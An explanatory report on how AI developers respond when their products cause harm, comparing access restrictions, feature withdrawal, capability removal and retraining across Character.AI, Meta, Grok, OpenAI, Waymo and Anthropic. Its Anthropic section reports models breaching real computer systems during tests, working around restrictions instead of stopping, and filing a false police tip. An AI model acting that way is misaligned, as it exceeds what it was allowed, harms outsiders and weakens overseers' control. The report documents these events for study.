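# Removing Access or Fixing Behavior: How AI Developers Respond When a Product Causes Harm

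## What can a developer change when its AI product harms people?

AI products sometimes harm their users or other people. A chatbot can encourage a teenager's plan for suicide, an image generator can turn a stranger's photograph into pornography, a coding assistant can help a thief break into a company's network, and a driverless car can hit a pedestrian. The developer, which trains the AI model and usually runs the product built around it, has four broad options. It can limit who uses the product, switch off part of it, make the model unable to do the harmful thing, or train the model to respond better. These options burden different people. Closing a chatbot to minors takes it away from many who were never in danger, whereas retraining it lets everyone keep using it but makes their safety depend on whether the training worked.

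The options are clearest in chatbots, because many separate parts lie between a user and a reply. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude each combine a language model (a program that generates text piece by piece, using patterns learned from other text) with a good deal of other software.

### From sign-up to the screen

A user first encounters the account system, where a developer can refuse an account, close it, or attach different rules to it. Anthropic requires Claude.ai users to be at least 18 and to affirm this when they set up an account. If a user later mentions being younger, software flags the conversation for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT but treats them differently, and it keeps estimating users' ages after sign-up. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the signals include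 how long the account has existed, the hours when someone is active, and the age the user has stated.

A developer can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before every conversation. Claude's includes guidance on sensitive subjects. OpenAI wants its models to follow a "chain of command" that covers its own rules and the instructions of outside developers and users, so a new line from OpenAI can change replies to millions of people without any change to the model. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic can also add instructions during a single conversation when software detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware.

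The software that detects harmful content is usually a classifier, a separate and often small model that screens what goes into the main model or comes out of it and can block, replace or reroute a response. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, has unusually strict classifiers. They screen each prompt before it reaches the model, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic warns customers in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* that the classifiers also check search results, files and stored memories, so content the user never typed can trigger a block. A classifier can stop a harmless request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). Changing its threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier.

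If the prompt passes, the model writes its reply, and its training largely determines whether it complies, declines or points to a helpline. Checks continue while it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's safety tests at release, says that some classifiers monitor the model's internal activity instead of its words. If a classifier flags the reply, the system stops sending text to the user while it runs another check, then either resumes or ends the reply. A fast classifier also picks out conversations about biology or hacking and passes them to a slower model, which sorts each response by type of threat and blocks the high-risk ones. Users may notice only a delay, sometimes followed by missing content, according to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*.

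A developer can also change what appears on screen alongside the model's reply. When Anthropic's classifier detects talk of suicide, including in fiction, Claude.ai shows a banner with helplines, regardless of what the reply says. Developers can also use flags to decide how to treat an account. If OpenAI sees a worrying pattern, it may monitor the account more closely, apply stricter blocking, invite the user to apply for vetted access or, in serious cases, ban them.

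### What retraining involves

Developers first train a model to predict text from a huge collection of documents. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including harmful material. Post-training turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual two stages. The model first learns from example answers written by people or by existing models. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and the training software adjusts the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. Different signals may measure whether an answer is correct, whether users like it, and whether it fits the company's written standard of behavior, which OpenAI calls its Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution.

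*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a research paper on what happens when training rewards misbehavior, describes a small version of the process step by step. The researchers first trained a model on synthetic documents describing the rules of a constitution in various settings. They then had a model answer questions with the constitution in view and kept the answers and reasoning that were consistent with it. They trained on those answers without showing the constitution, so that the model would have to follow the rules without reading them. Finally, they ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which a second model scored each answer against the constitution. They mixed in mathematics and programming problems along the way.

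A behavioral fix means redoing part of the training, with new example answers, a new reward signal or a reworded standard. These parts interact, so training aimed at one fault can bring out another. OpenAI believes that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes that had each looked good alone, weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

### Four kinds of response

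An *access restriction* limits who may use a product, or where, when or for how long, without changing the model. One example is Anthropic's minimum age of 18. This is also an age gate, a rule that changes or blocks a service according to the user's age. All age gates depend on age assurance, the methods used to establish how old someone is.

*Feature withdrawal* switches off part of a product for some or all users. Anthropic built in an option to disable Claude's computer use tool, which lets the model operate a computer, for accounts that show signs of misuse. On a smaller scale, parents can manage voice conversations and image generation on a teenager's linked ChatGPT account, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*.

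*Capability removal* makes the model itself unable to do something. For example, a developer can leave every text on making nerve agents out of the training data, or try to erase the knowledge afterward. The removal has worked if the model still lacks the ability with all its filters off. Fable 5 fails this test for hacking. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* points out that without its safeguards, Fable 5 has the same abilities as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had judged too capable at hacking for general release.

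A *behavioral fix* is further training that changes how a model responds while users keep access to it. OpenAI used post-training to teach Astra its rules for users under 18, so that the model itself should decline romantic roleplay when the product identifies the user as a minor.

### Measures that fall between the definitions

A developer can edit the system prompt to change the product's replies without removing access to it. This has the same purpose as a behavioral fix, but it doesn't retrain the model, and deleting the added line undoes it. It works as a stopgap until the developer can fix the behavior through training.

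A classifier that blocks output is harder to categorize. It leaves the model's abilities and tendencies unchanged, so it is neither capability removal nor a behavioral fix. If it blocks a topic for every user, it amounts to feature withdrawal. If vetted users are exempt, it is also an access restriction, and the exemption can make a large difference. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates a security flaw). It completed 92% under Daybreak Blue, an arrangement for a limited set of organizations doing defensive work. Trained refusals as well as filters may explain the gap, but the model plainly had the ability in both cases.

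Fable 5 reroutes many of the requests it blocks. A flagged biology question goes to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Users who turn off this switching get a block instead. Anthropic has in effect withdrawn its strongest model for one subject, which feels to the user like capability removal even though Fable 5 itself is unchanged. Developers can also reroute requests to a model chosen for how it behaves. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test that sent individual sensitive and emotional messages to models designed to handle them with extra care; Willison (2025), a programmer's blog, reproduces the statement. Users in that test got answers from differently trained models while the default model stayed the same, so the measure falls somewhere between withdrawing a feature and fixing behavior.

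A separate teen version can combine behavioral fixes, feature withdrawal and access restrictions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a service for anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's system estimates to be under 18. The model there should not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence, which is a behavioral fix to the extent that training produces it. Limits on some sensitive content are closer to feature withdrawal, and the Quiet Hours that parents can set, when ChatGPT is unavailable, are an access restriction. Even the trained behavior protects only the teenagers whom the age check identifies. OpenAI tested Astra against its teen standards with the under-18 protections switched on, so the scores probably reflect the combined measures more than the training alone. Astra's adjustable refusals also combine training with restrictions on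 particular accounts. OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of hacking requests, then applies that stricter setting to accounts it considers high-risk.

A daily time limit is an access restriction. It caps how long someone can use the chatbot but does not change what the chatbot writes during that time. A reminder to take a break does not restrict access, because the user can keep going. People who favor limits may still disagree about who should set them. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, recommends time limits as a tool for parents but opposes them as a regulation.

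Retiring a model counts as feature withdrawal if the product still offers other models, and as an access restriction for all users if it doesn't. Neither is capability removal, because the developer still has the model with all its old abilities. If a successor replaces it, users see new behavior under a familiar name and may find the change hard to distinguish from a behavioral fix.

### Speed, reversal, breadth and knowledge of the user

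The table gives the typical pattern for each response. The times are rough, and a particular product can depart from them.

| Response | Time to take effect | Reversal | Who feels it | What the developer must know about the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access restriction | Hours or days for a rule; longer for a reliable age check | Easy for the developer; a wrongly excluded user may have to prove something | The whole excluded group, at risk or not | Age, location, identity or past conduct |
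| Feature withdrawal | Hours or days | Easy | Everyone who used the feature, unless it covers selected accounts | Nothing, if it applies to all |
| Capability removal | Often months, if it needs a new training run | Hard; the model has to learn the material again | Everyone, including legitimate users | Nothing |
| Behavioral fix | Usually weeks or months | Possible by restoring an earlier model | Potentially everyone, though the change can depend on the conversation | Nothing for a general fix; age or risk for a conditional one |

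How quickly a developer can fix a model's behavior depends mostly on whether the fix requires training. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished in about 24 hours. The rollback was possible because OpenAI already had a better version to restore. If every version has the same fault, only slower methods remain. By then OpenAI had made five major updates to the same model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each with new post-training, which suggests the usual pace of such work but not the fastest possible.

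Developers can also act sooner by blocking a whole topic. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for finer safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A writer at Understanding AI was moved to a weaker model after asking "What is protein?" Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, and in its tests the new version cut biology-related rerouting by about 85%. Professional biology research remained largely off limits. Restricting accounts instead of topics affects fewer people but causes its own mistakes, and OpenAI concedes that account-level enforcement is "a coarse tool" in fields where attackers and defenders ask for similar things.

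Some restrictions are easier for users to reverse than others. An adult whom ChatGPT has misclassified as a teenager can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification service. Someone who uses OpenAI's models through another company's app may have no way to regain access. The app's maker can assign each user an identifier, and if OpenAI blocks that identifier over risky biology or chemistry requests, OpenAI cannot currently unblock it, according to its *Safety checks*.

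Access restrictions need facts about a person, while training and classifiers can often work from the conversation alone. A model that responds well to a suicidal message can do so whether the writer is 15 or 50. This is one reason Ambrose prefers targeted safeguards to age checks for all users, and would have a parent mark a device as a child's once so that each chatbot need not collect more personal data. The difference is greatest in apps that other companies build with OpenAI's models. OpenAI may know a user of these apps only by a scrambled string of characters, and app makers don't have to send even that. An age gate then has little information to use, but what the model learned in training still applies in every app.

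## What have companies done after harm, and in what order?

Companies have often tried filters or new training first and removed access later. Character.AI has the longest history of doing this. Its users create chatbot characters, talk with them by text or voice, and can publish them for others to use. The company marketed the service as "AI that feels alive" and set the minimum age at 13, according to *Character.AI*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

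### Character.AI, from filters to a ban

In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide that year after months of intimate conversations with its characters. Garcia argued that these conversations amounted to grooming and sexual abuse and caused his breakdown and death, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*. Two families in Texas also sued, over children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot had told one child to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*.

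Character.AI responded to Garcia's suit the day she filed it, with changes meant to block minors from sexual dialogue, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. By the end of 2024 it had also introduced a separate model for users under 18 with stricter filters, combining a behavioral fix with classifiers. Teenagers kept their access to the characters, and their protection depended on the age on their account.

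Reporters kept finding dangerous characters. Shortly after Garcia sued, Futurism found many devoted to suicide. Some profiles advertised skill in "suicide prevention", but the characters drew users into roleplay that romanticized suicide. One discouraged a tester from contacting a suicide hotline. The review came too early to judge the under-18 model.

A year later the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, with which users had held more than 3,000 conversations. The character kept flirting with an adult reporter after she told it she was a child. If her account listed an adult's age, the under-18 model was not used, and the test mainly showed how little protection a child with a false birth date would have had.

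Retraining could solve only part of the problem, because users wrote the characters. The BBC had found characters imitating two dead British teenagers, and Fortune found some imitating Setzer. Character.AI took down several that the Bureau had flagged, but users could still create more.

On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, meaning free conversation with a character, by November 25. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower in stages. It also promised a new age-assurance system. Meanwhile, it judged users' ages by the type of character they chose to talk to, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

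Character.AI's announcement, quoted in Futurism's *Scratch That*, cited news reports and questions from regulators, including how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly." Better filters could not have answered that question, because it concerns the effect of the conversations themselves. The announcement did not mention the lawsuits, according to the same article. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was also examining Character.AI and six other companies at the time. The company's concern about chat may well have been sincere, but it also had strong legal reasons to act.

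Minors could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, generate images within safety limits, and reread their old chats. The company had therefore withdrawn only one feature from minors. In a passage Gizmodo quoted, it described its steps as "more conservative than our peers." Its chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, said a user backlash would not change the decision.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but said the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect privacy while doing so. She said it also had not addressed how suddenly losing the chats might affect teenagers who had come to depend on them. She argued, too, that the design features that encourage dependence remained in place and affect adults as well. Changing the product's design or the model's behavior might address that last objection,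 which an age gate cannot do.

The company still faced legal trouble after the ban, much of it over earlier conduct. Kentucky sued on January 8, 2026. Bloomberg's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls the suit the first chatbot harm case brought by a state. Early that year, Character.AI also settled several suits over harm to teenagers, according to Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

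On October 12, 2026, Character.ai filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows a business to keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells its assets. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The ban on minors probably does not explain the bankruptcy, though it may have lost the company some business. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company said in its court filings that legal costs had contributed, but that the business would have been unsustainable even without them.

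Withdrawing the chat feature had stopped new conversations, but Character.AI still held the old ones when it put its data up for sale. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the records covered more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. They included private chats, location-related data and internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. The first bidder, a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it, offered $10 million under terms that did not limit how it could use or resell the information. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject those terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations from any sale.

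On December 2, 2026, Character.AI announced that the same bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, had won the consumer platform with a bid of more than $32 million. The service will keep running, and adult users will keep their characters and chat histories. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) states that the buyer will not receive under-18 users' accounts or any data associated with them. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8. If it approves the sale, minors may lose the features they kept in 2025, unless the new owner lets them register again.

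### Meta pauses its characters for teenagers

Meta offers a general-purpose assistant and AI characters in Instagram, Facebook and its other apps. In August 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and comment on their attractiveness. Meta called the examples inaccurate and said it had removed them. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested Meta's chatbots and found that they took part in planning dangerous activities and dismissed legitimate requests for help. It rated the companion versions unsafe for anyone under 18.

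Meta first changed what its chatbots could discuss. It promised to steer them away from sexual conversations with minors, as *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports. By October 2025 it was blocking romantic or sexual exchanges with teenagers, according to eWeek's *Meta Rolls Out New AI Parental Controls Amid Rising Concerns*. Teenagers could talk only to a limited group of characters focused on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. Parents could cap total time in an app, including time with the chatbots, at as little as 15 minutes a day.

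Meta next planned to give parents more control. On October 17, 2025, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced tools that would let parents block particular characters, turn off private chats with all of them, and see which topics their teenagers discussed (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). They expected the tools to begin arriving early in 2026.

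On January 23, 2026, before releasing its planned parental controls for AI characters, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to the characters worldwide in the coming weeks. The pause covered anyone who had given a teenager's birthday and anyone Meta identified as a suspected teenager using its age prediction technology. Teenagers could still use the Meta AI assistant, with age-appropriate protections. Common Sense Media had also criticized the assistant, after finding safety failures in every version of Meta AI it tested.

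Meta said it paused access because it was building a new version of the characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to that version. Access would return when the "updated experience" was ready. *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026) reports that the company planned to keep the new characters to education, sports and hobbies. The existing characters for teenagers were already supposed to keep to such topics, so the main improvement seems to be parental oversight, and perhaps how reliably the characters follow the rules. Meta did not give a safety score or error rate that the new version would have to reach.

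Meta also faced legal pressure when it paused access. The FTC and the Texas attorney general had opened investigations, and a child safety case brought by New Mexico was due to go to trial early the next month. Meta's lawyers had tried to keep testimony about its chatbots out of that trial, according to Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026). Like Character.AI, Meta had reasons to remove the feature quickly whether or not its engineers believed they could fix it.

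There is no clear sign that the pause has ended. When Meta updated its announcement on April 16, 2026 to clarify that the film industry had not endorsed its content ratings, it left the notice of the pause in place and did not mention a return. *Meta Forced to Make Massive Changes Limiting How Minors Can Use Instagram* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Meta agreed in August to broader changes to protect children on its platforms. That agreement gives Meta another reason to be careful about bringing the characters back.

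### Grok's limits on editing photographs

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot available in its own app and on the social network X. Around the end of 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs to undress people or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. The people in the pictures had not agreed to this, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

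xAI first restricted access. On January 9, 2026 it limited image requests made to Grok in public posts on X to paying subscribers. X argued that this would make people who broke the law or its rules easier to hold accountable. But subscribers could still make the images, and people who didn't pay could use Grok's separate app. The British prime minister's office objected that the company had turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service.

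Five days later, X announced technical measures to stop its Grok account from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for paying users. X also said it would block users from generating such images in places where they were illegal. The company had moved from limiting who could use the tool to limiting what it would do. X described the measures as technical blocks on particular requests, so they were closer to a narrow feature withdrawal than to a behavioral fix.

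Nine Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another. They asked for sexualized versions, often warning that the person had not consented or would be humiliated. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month. With so few requests, the fall from 82% to 67% could be chance, and neither figure measures ordinary use because the reporters were looking for failures. Still, the results suggest that Grok had no effective block across the whole product. Reuters also found that Grok's public account on X had stopped producing sexualized images in such large numbers. The new limits appear to have worked better on public posts than on private requests.

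### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI acted in the opposite order, restricting its product first and then planning to loosen it for adults. By October, it was facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide and had begun to test rerouting sensitive conversations. That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for users' mental health, but that it now had better tools and would allow verified adults to have erotic conversations from December. People came to call the plan "adult mode."

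OpenAI's plan to offer erotic content to adults depended on separating them from minors, and the release date slipped into 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that OpenAI's own advisers on well-being opposed the plan. They worried about emotional dependence and about minors gaining access, and the company's age prediction was misclassifying about 12% of minors as adults. By then OpenAI had limited the plan to text, without images, voice or video. This narrowed the range of material but did not address attachment to a chatbot, which text alone can encourage.

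Later that month OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely. According to the Financial Times, it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding whether to release it. OpenAI did not specify which findings would be good enough. Adult mode had been promised but never released, so shelving it prevented a possible harm rather than responding to one it had caused. In August 2026, OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, a separate version for minors, amid what ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) calls a string of lawsuits over harm to young people.

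### Driverless cars on freeways

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, stopped a service first and left the repair for later. In November 2026 several of its cars drove into a freeway construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and that the cars hit nothing. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11, and the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) that this was Waymo's second such pause of the year.

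Waymo's pause on freeway rides was an access restriction because it limited where the cars could go. A week later, they were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. This kind of limit is easier to enforce than an age gate because the company chooses the routes, while users can lie about their age. In California, Waymo also needs the state to lift its ban before freeway rides can resume.

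Waymo issued two safety recalls on the same day that month, according to the car website Carscoops. In the United States, a manufacturer that issues a recall must notify regulators of the safety defect and remedy it. Waymo can often do this by sending new software to its cars, which is comparable to a behavioral fix for a chatbot. But by November 30, one of the recalls still had no remedy. A company can therefore disclose a fault well before it knows how to correct it, and limiting where the cars drive is one way to reduce the danger in the meantime.

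### Anthropic disconnects its tests

Anthropic took access away from its own model but not from its customers. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed that some of its most powerful models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests before release. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A model given a hacking exercise could therefore reach targets outside the exercise.

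Anthropic responded by improving its monitoring. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier built to detect when a model tries to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched records of recent internal tests and found setup mistakes that models had taken advantage of, though none had led to a break-in on an outside system.

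On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the websites were run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one of the company's smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

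Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is closest to feature withdrawal, so the model's habit of working around restrictions would still need a behavioral fix. Tests without a live connection are less likely to harm outsiders, but safety researchers may learn less from them about how a model behaves on the real internet, where customers will use it.

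### The usual order and the exceptions

| Case | Harm or risk | First response | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Sexual and suicidal conversations with minors; deaths and self-harm alleged in lawsuits | Filters and a separate under-18 model | Two-hour limit, then no open-ended chat for minors |
| Meta's AI characters | Romantic conversations with minors; unsafe replies in tests | New rules on topics; parental controls announced | Characters paused for teenagers |
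| Grok | Sexualized images of real people, including children | Some image requests limited to paying users | Edits into revealing clothing blocked for all users of Grok's X account |
| OpenAI's adult mode | Feared dependence and exposure of minors | Release delayed and plan cut to text | Plan shelved |
| Waymo | Cars entering a closed freeway | Driverless freeway rides paused | Ban in California still to be lifted |
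| Anthropic's evaluations | Claude acting on real systems and websites | Monitoring and a blocking classifier | Live internet access suspended |

Character.AI and Meta both began by changing what their chatbots could say to minors, and later closed the riskiest feature to them while leaving others open. Anthropic's tests progressed similarly, from closer monitoring to disconnection. The order alone does not prove that the earlier fixes had failed. Both chatbot companies closed the feature to minors during investigations and lawsuits, when doing so was faster than improving the chatbots' behavior and easier to demonstrate to a regulator.

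These cases also make removing access look more common than it is, because when training or a rollback solves a problem, nobody loses the product and the story usually ends sooner. After an April 2025 update made ChatGPT too flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version within days and didn't exclude any group of users.

Waymo reversed the order and took its cars off the freeway before fixing the software, probably because a car that misreads a road closure can kill someone on its next trip. Anthropic similarly launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then narrowed the block weeks later. xAI also restricted access first, limiting Grok's image editing to subscribers. This was a poor choice because paying for a subscription did not make anyone less likely to misuse a photograph, and xAI had to limit the editing itself within a week.

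## How far does training change a model's behavior toward people at risk?

Reporters and nonprofits kept finding dangerous replies after Character.AI and Meta changed how their chatbots spoke to minors, but their tests could not measure how many such replies the changes had prevented. OpenAI made a comparable fix on October 3, 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. Later that month, it published figures on how much the replies had improved.

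### Retraining ChatGPT for people in distress

A behavioral fix begins with a written standard, because a developer must define good replies before it can reward them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the company's detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the warning signs in such conversations and to good and bad responses. The work covered three kinds of risk: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance, meaning an attachment to ChatGPT that harms a person's relationships, well-being or ability to meet obligations. OpenAI also spelled out several goals in its Model Spec, including that the model should avoid affirming baseless beliefs that may stem from mental distress and pay closer attention to indirect hints of suicide risk.

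More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI. Some wrote ideal replies, while others rated the replies of different models or advised on the approach. Ideal replies can serve as examples in the first stage of post-training, and ratings can help a developer decide what to reward in the second. In one example the company published, a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model acknowledges the fear but tells the user plainly that aircraft cannot steal thoughts. It then offers a short exercise for calming panic and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend.

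Developers normally test a retrained model on conversations kept out of its training, since a model can repeat familiar answers without having learned the general rule. For each kind of risk, OpenAI used more than 1,000 conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies. Automated graders scored the answers against the taxonomies. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately reviewed more than 1,800 replies from the new model and older models. After the release, OpenAI estimated how often replies in ordinary use still fell short of its standard.

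| Kind of risk | Fall in substandard replies in ordinary use | Automated score on hard conversations, before and after | Fall in undesired replies, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 27% → 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% → 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 50% → 97% | 42% |

A likely reason the clinicians saw less improvement is that they also noticed faults outside the written standard that guided the training, while the automated graders applied that same standard. The difference in baselines does not explain the result. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns compare it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), GPT-5 had already reduced poor replies in mental health emergencies by more than 25%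 compared with GPT-4o, so the clinicians' comparison should have shown a larger gain.

Retraining may account for only part of the improvement in ordinary use, because OpenAI was also rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models, expanding access to crisis hotlines and adding reminders to take breaks.

The clinicians also often disagreed with one another. They agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with about half the time for two people choosing between two labels at random. Training can bring a model closer to a written standard, but in roughly a quarter of these comparisons the experts disagreed about whether the reply was good.

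### Results from later models

Later models did not keep every gain. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025), the successor to the retrained model scored 88% on the hard mental health conversations, down from 94%, and 95% on emotional reliance, down from 99%. Early measurements from live use suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had little statistical confidence in either. A second model in the same release, which reasons for longer before it answers, scored 68% on mental health. That was up from its predecessor's 47%, but retraining one model had clearly not fixed the others in the product.

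OpenAI's principles for users under 18 call for extra care with subjects such as self-harm, disordered eating, dangerous activities and requests to keep unsafe behavior secret. The company first published separate scores against its teen standards in *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August. The test conversations are difficult ones based on real use, and a higher score means more of the model's replies met the standard.

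| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |

In OpenAI's September tests, GPT-6 Astra, which had learned the teen rules in post-training, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all six subjects and improved most on the two where Sol had been weakest. But OpenAI found no statistically significant differences between Astra and the earlier models, so even the larger gains may be partly due to chance. Astra still broke the teen standard in nearly one in five of the hard eating-disorder cases. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, an outside before-and-after test from Common Sense Media that looked at the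 product as a whole, found that some protections got worse with the new teen version.

In August 2026 Transluce, a research group that studies how AI systems behave, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It tested 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, released between May 2024 and July 2026. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes handled creative writing and roleplay about suicide poorly. This weakness matters particularly for companion chatbots, since roleplay is much of what people use them for.

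OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymized information about how people use their chatbots for mental health support, which made the simulated users more realistic. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also let Transluce study how their consumer apps differ from the developer interfaces that most outside testers use. Tests through a developer interface may miss safeguards or faults that exist only in the app.

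Most tests of this kind concentrate on emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) argues that this leaves a gap, because people also ask chatbots about everyday stress, difficult relationships and how to support someone they care about. OpenAI built the new test with more than 80 licensed mental health experts to cover these conversations, and its October system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes it among the health tests. The test still grades only what the model writes, so a high score can't show that a person in crisis felt calmer, called a helpline or told anyone what was wrong.

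### Long conversations and weeks of use

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. The model might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentioned suicidal intent, then give an answer that violated its safeguards after many more messages. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a long history of bad replies probably makes another more likely. OpenAI's hard tests recreate this situation, typically beginning with very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models.

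Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations chosen because they were likely to go wrong. A different test in August 2026, in which a simulated user adapts to whatever the model writes, was less reassuring. On self-harm, the share of all the model's replies that complied with OpenAI's policies fell from 96.7% for the June model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users, and it planned to investigate the discrepancy.

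A score per reply can make a long conversation look safer than it is. If a conversation contains 20 replies and each fails independently, about 49% of such conversations would include at least one bad reply at the June rate, and about 88% would at the August rate. Real failures probably cluster in particular conversations, which would lower both figures, and the test is deliberately harder than ordinary use. Still, a fall of less than seven points per reply can mean a much larger change over a long conversation.

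Some warning signs emerge only over several conversations. OpenAI has tested Astra with a safeguard called safety context, which combines signals from different conversations for the model to consider. This safeguard supplements the training. OpenAI has called it "a difficult, long-term challenge" to recognize risks that become clear only over time.

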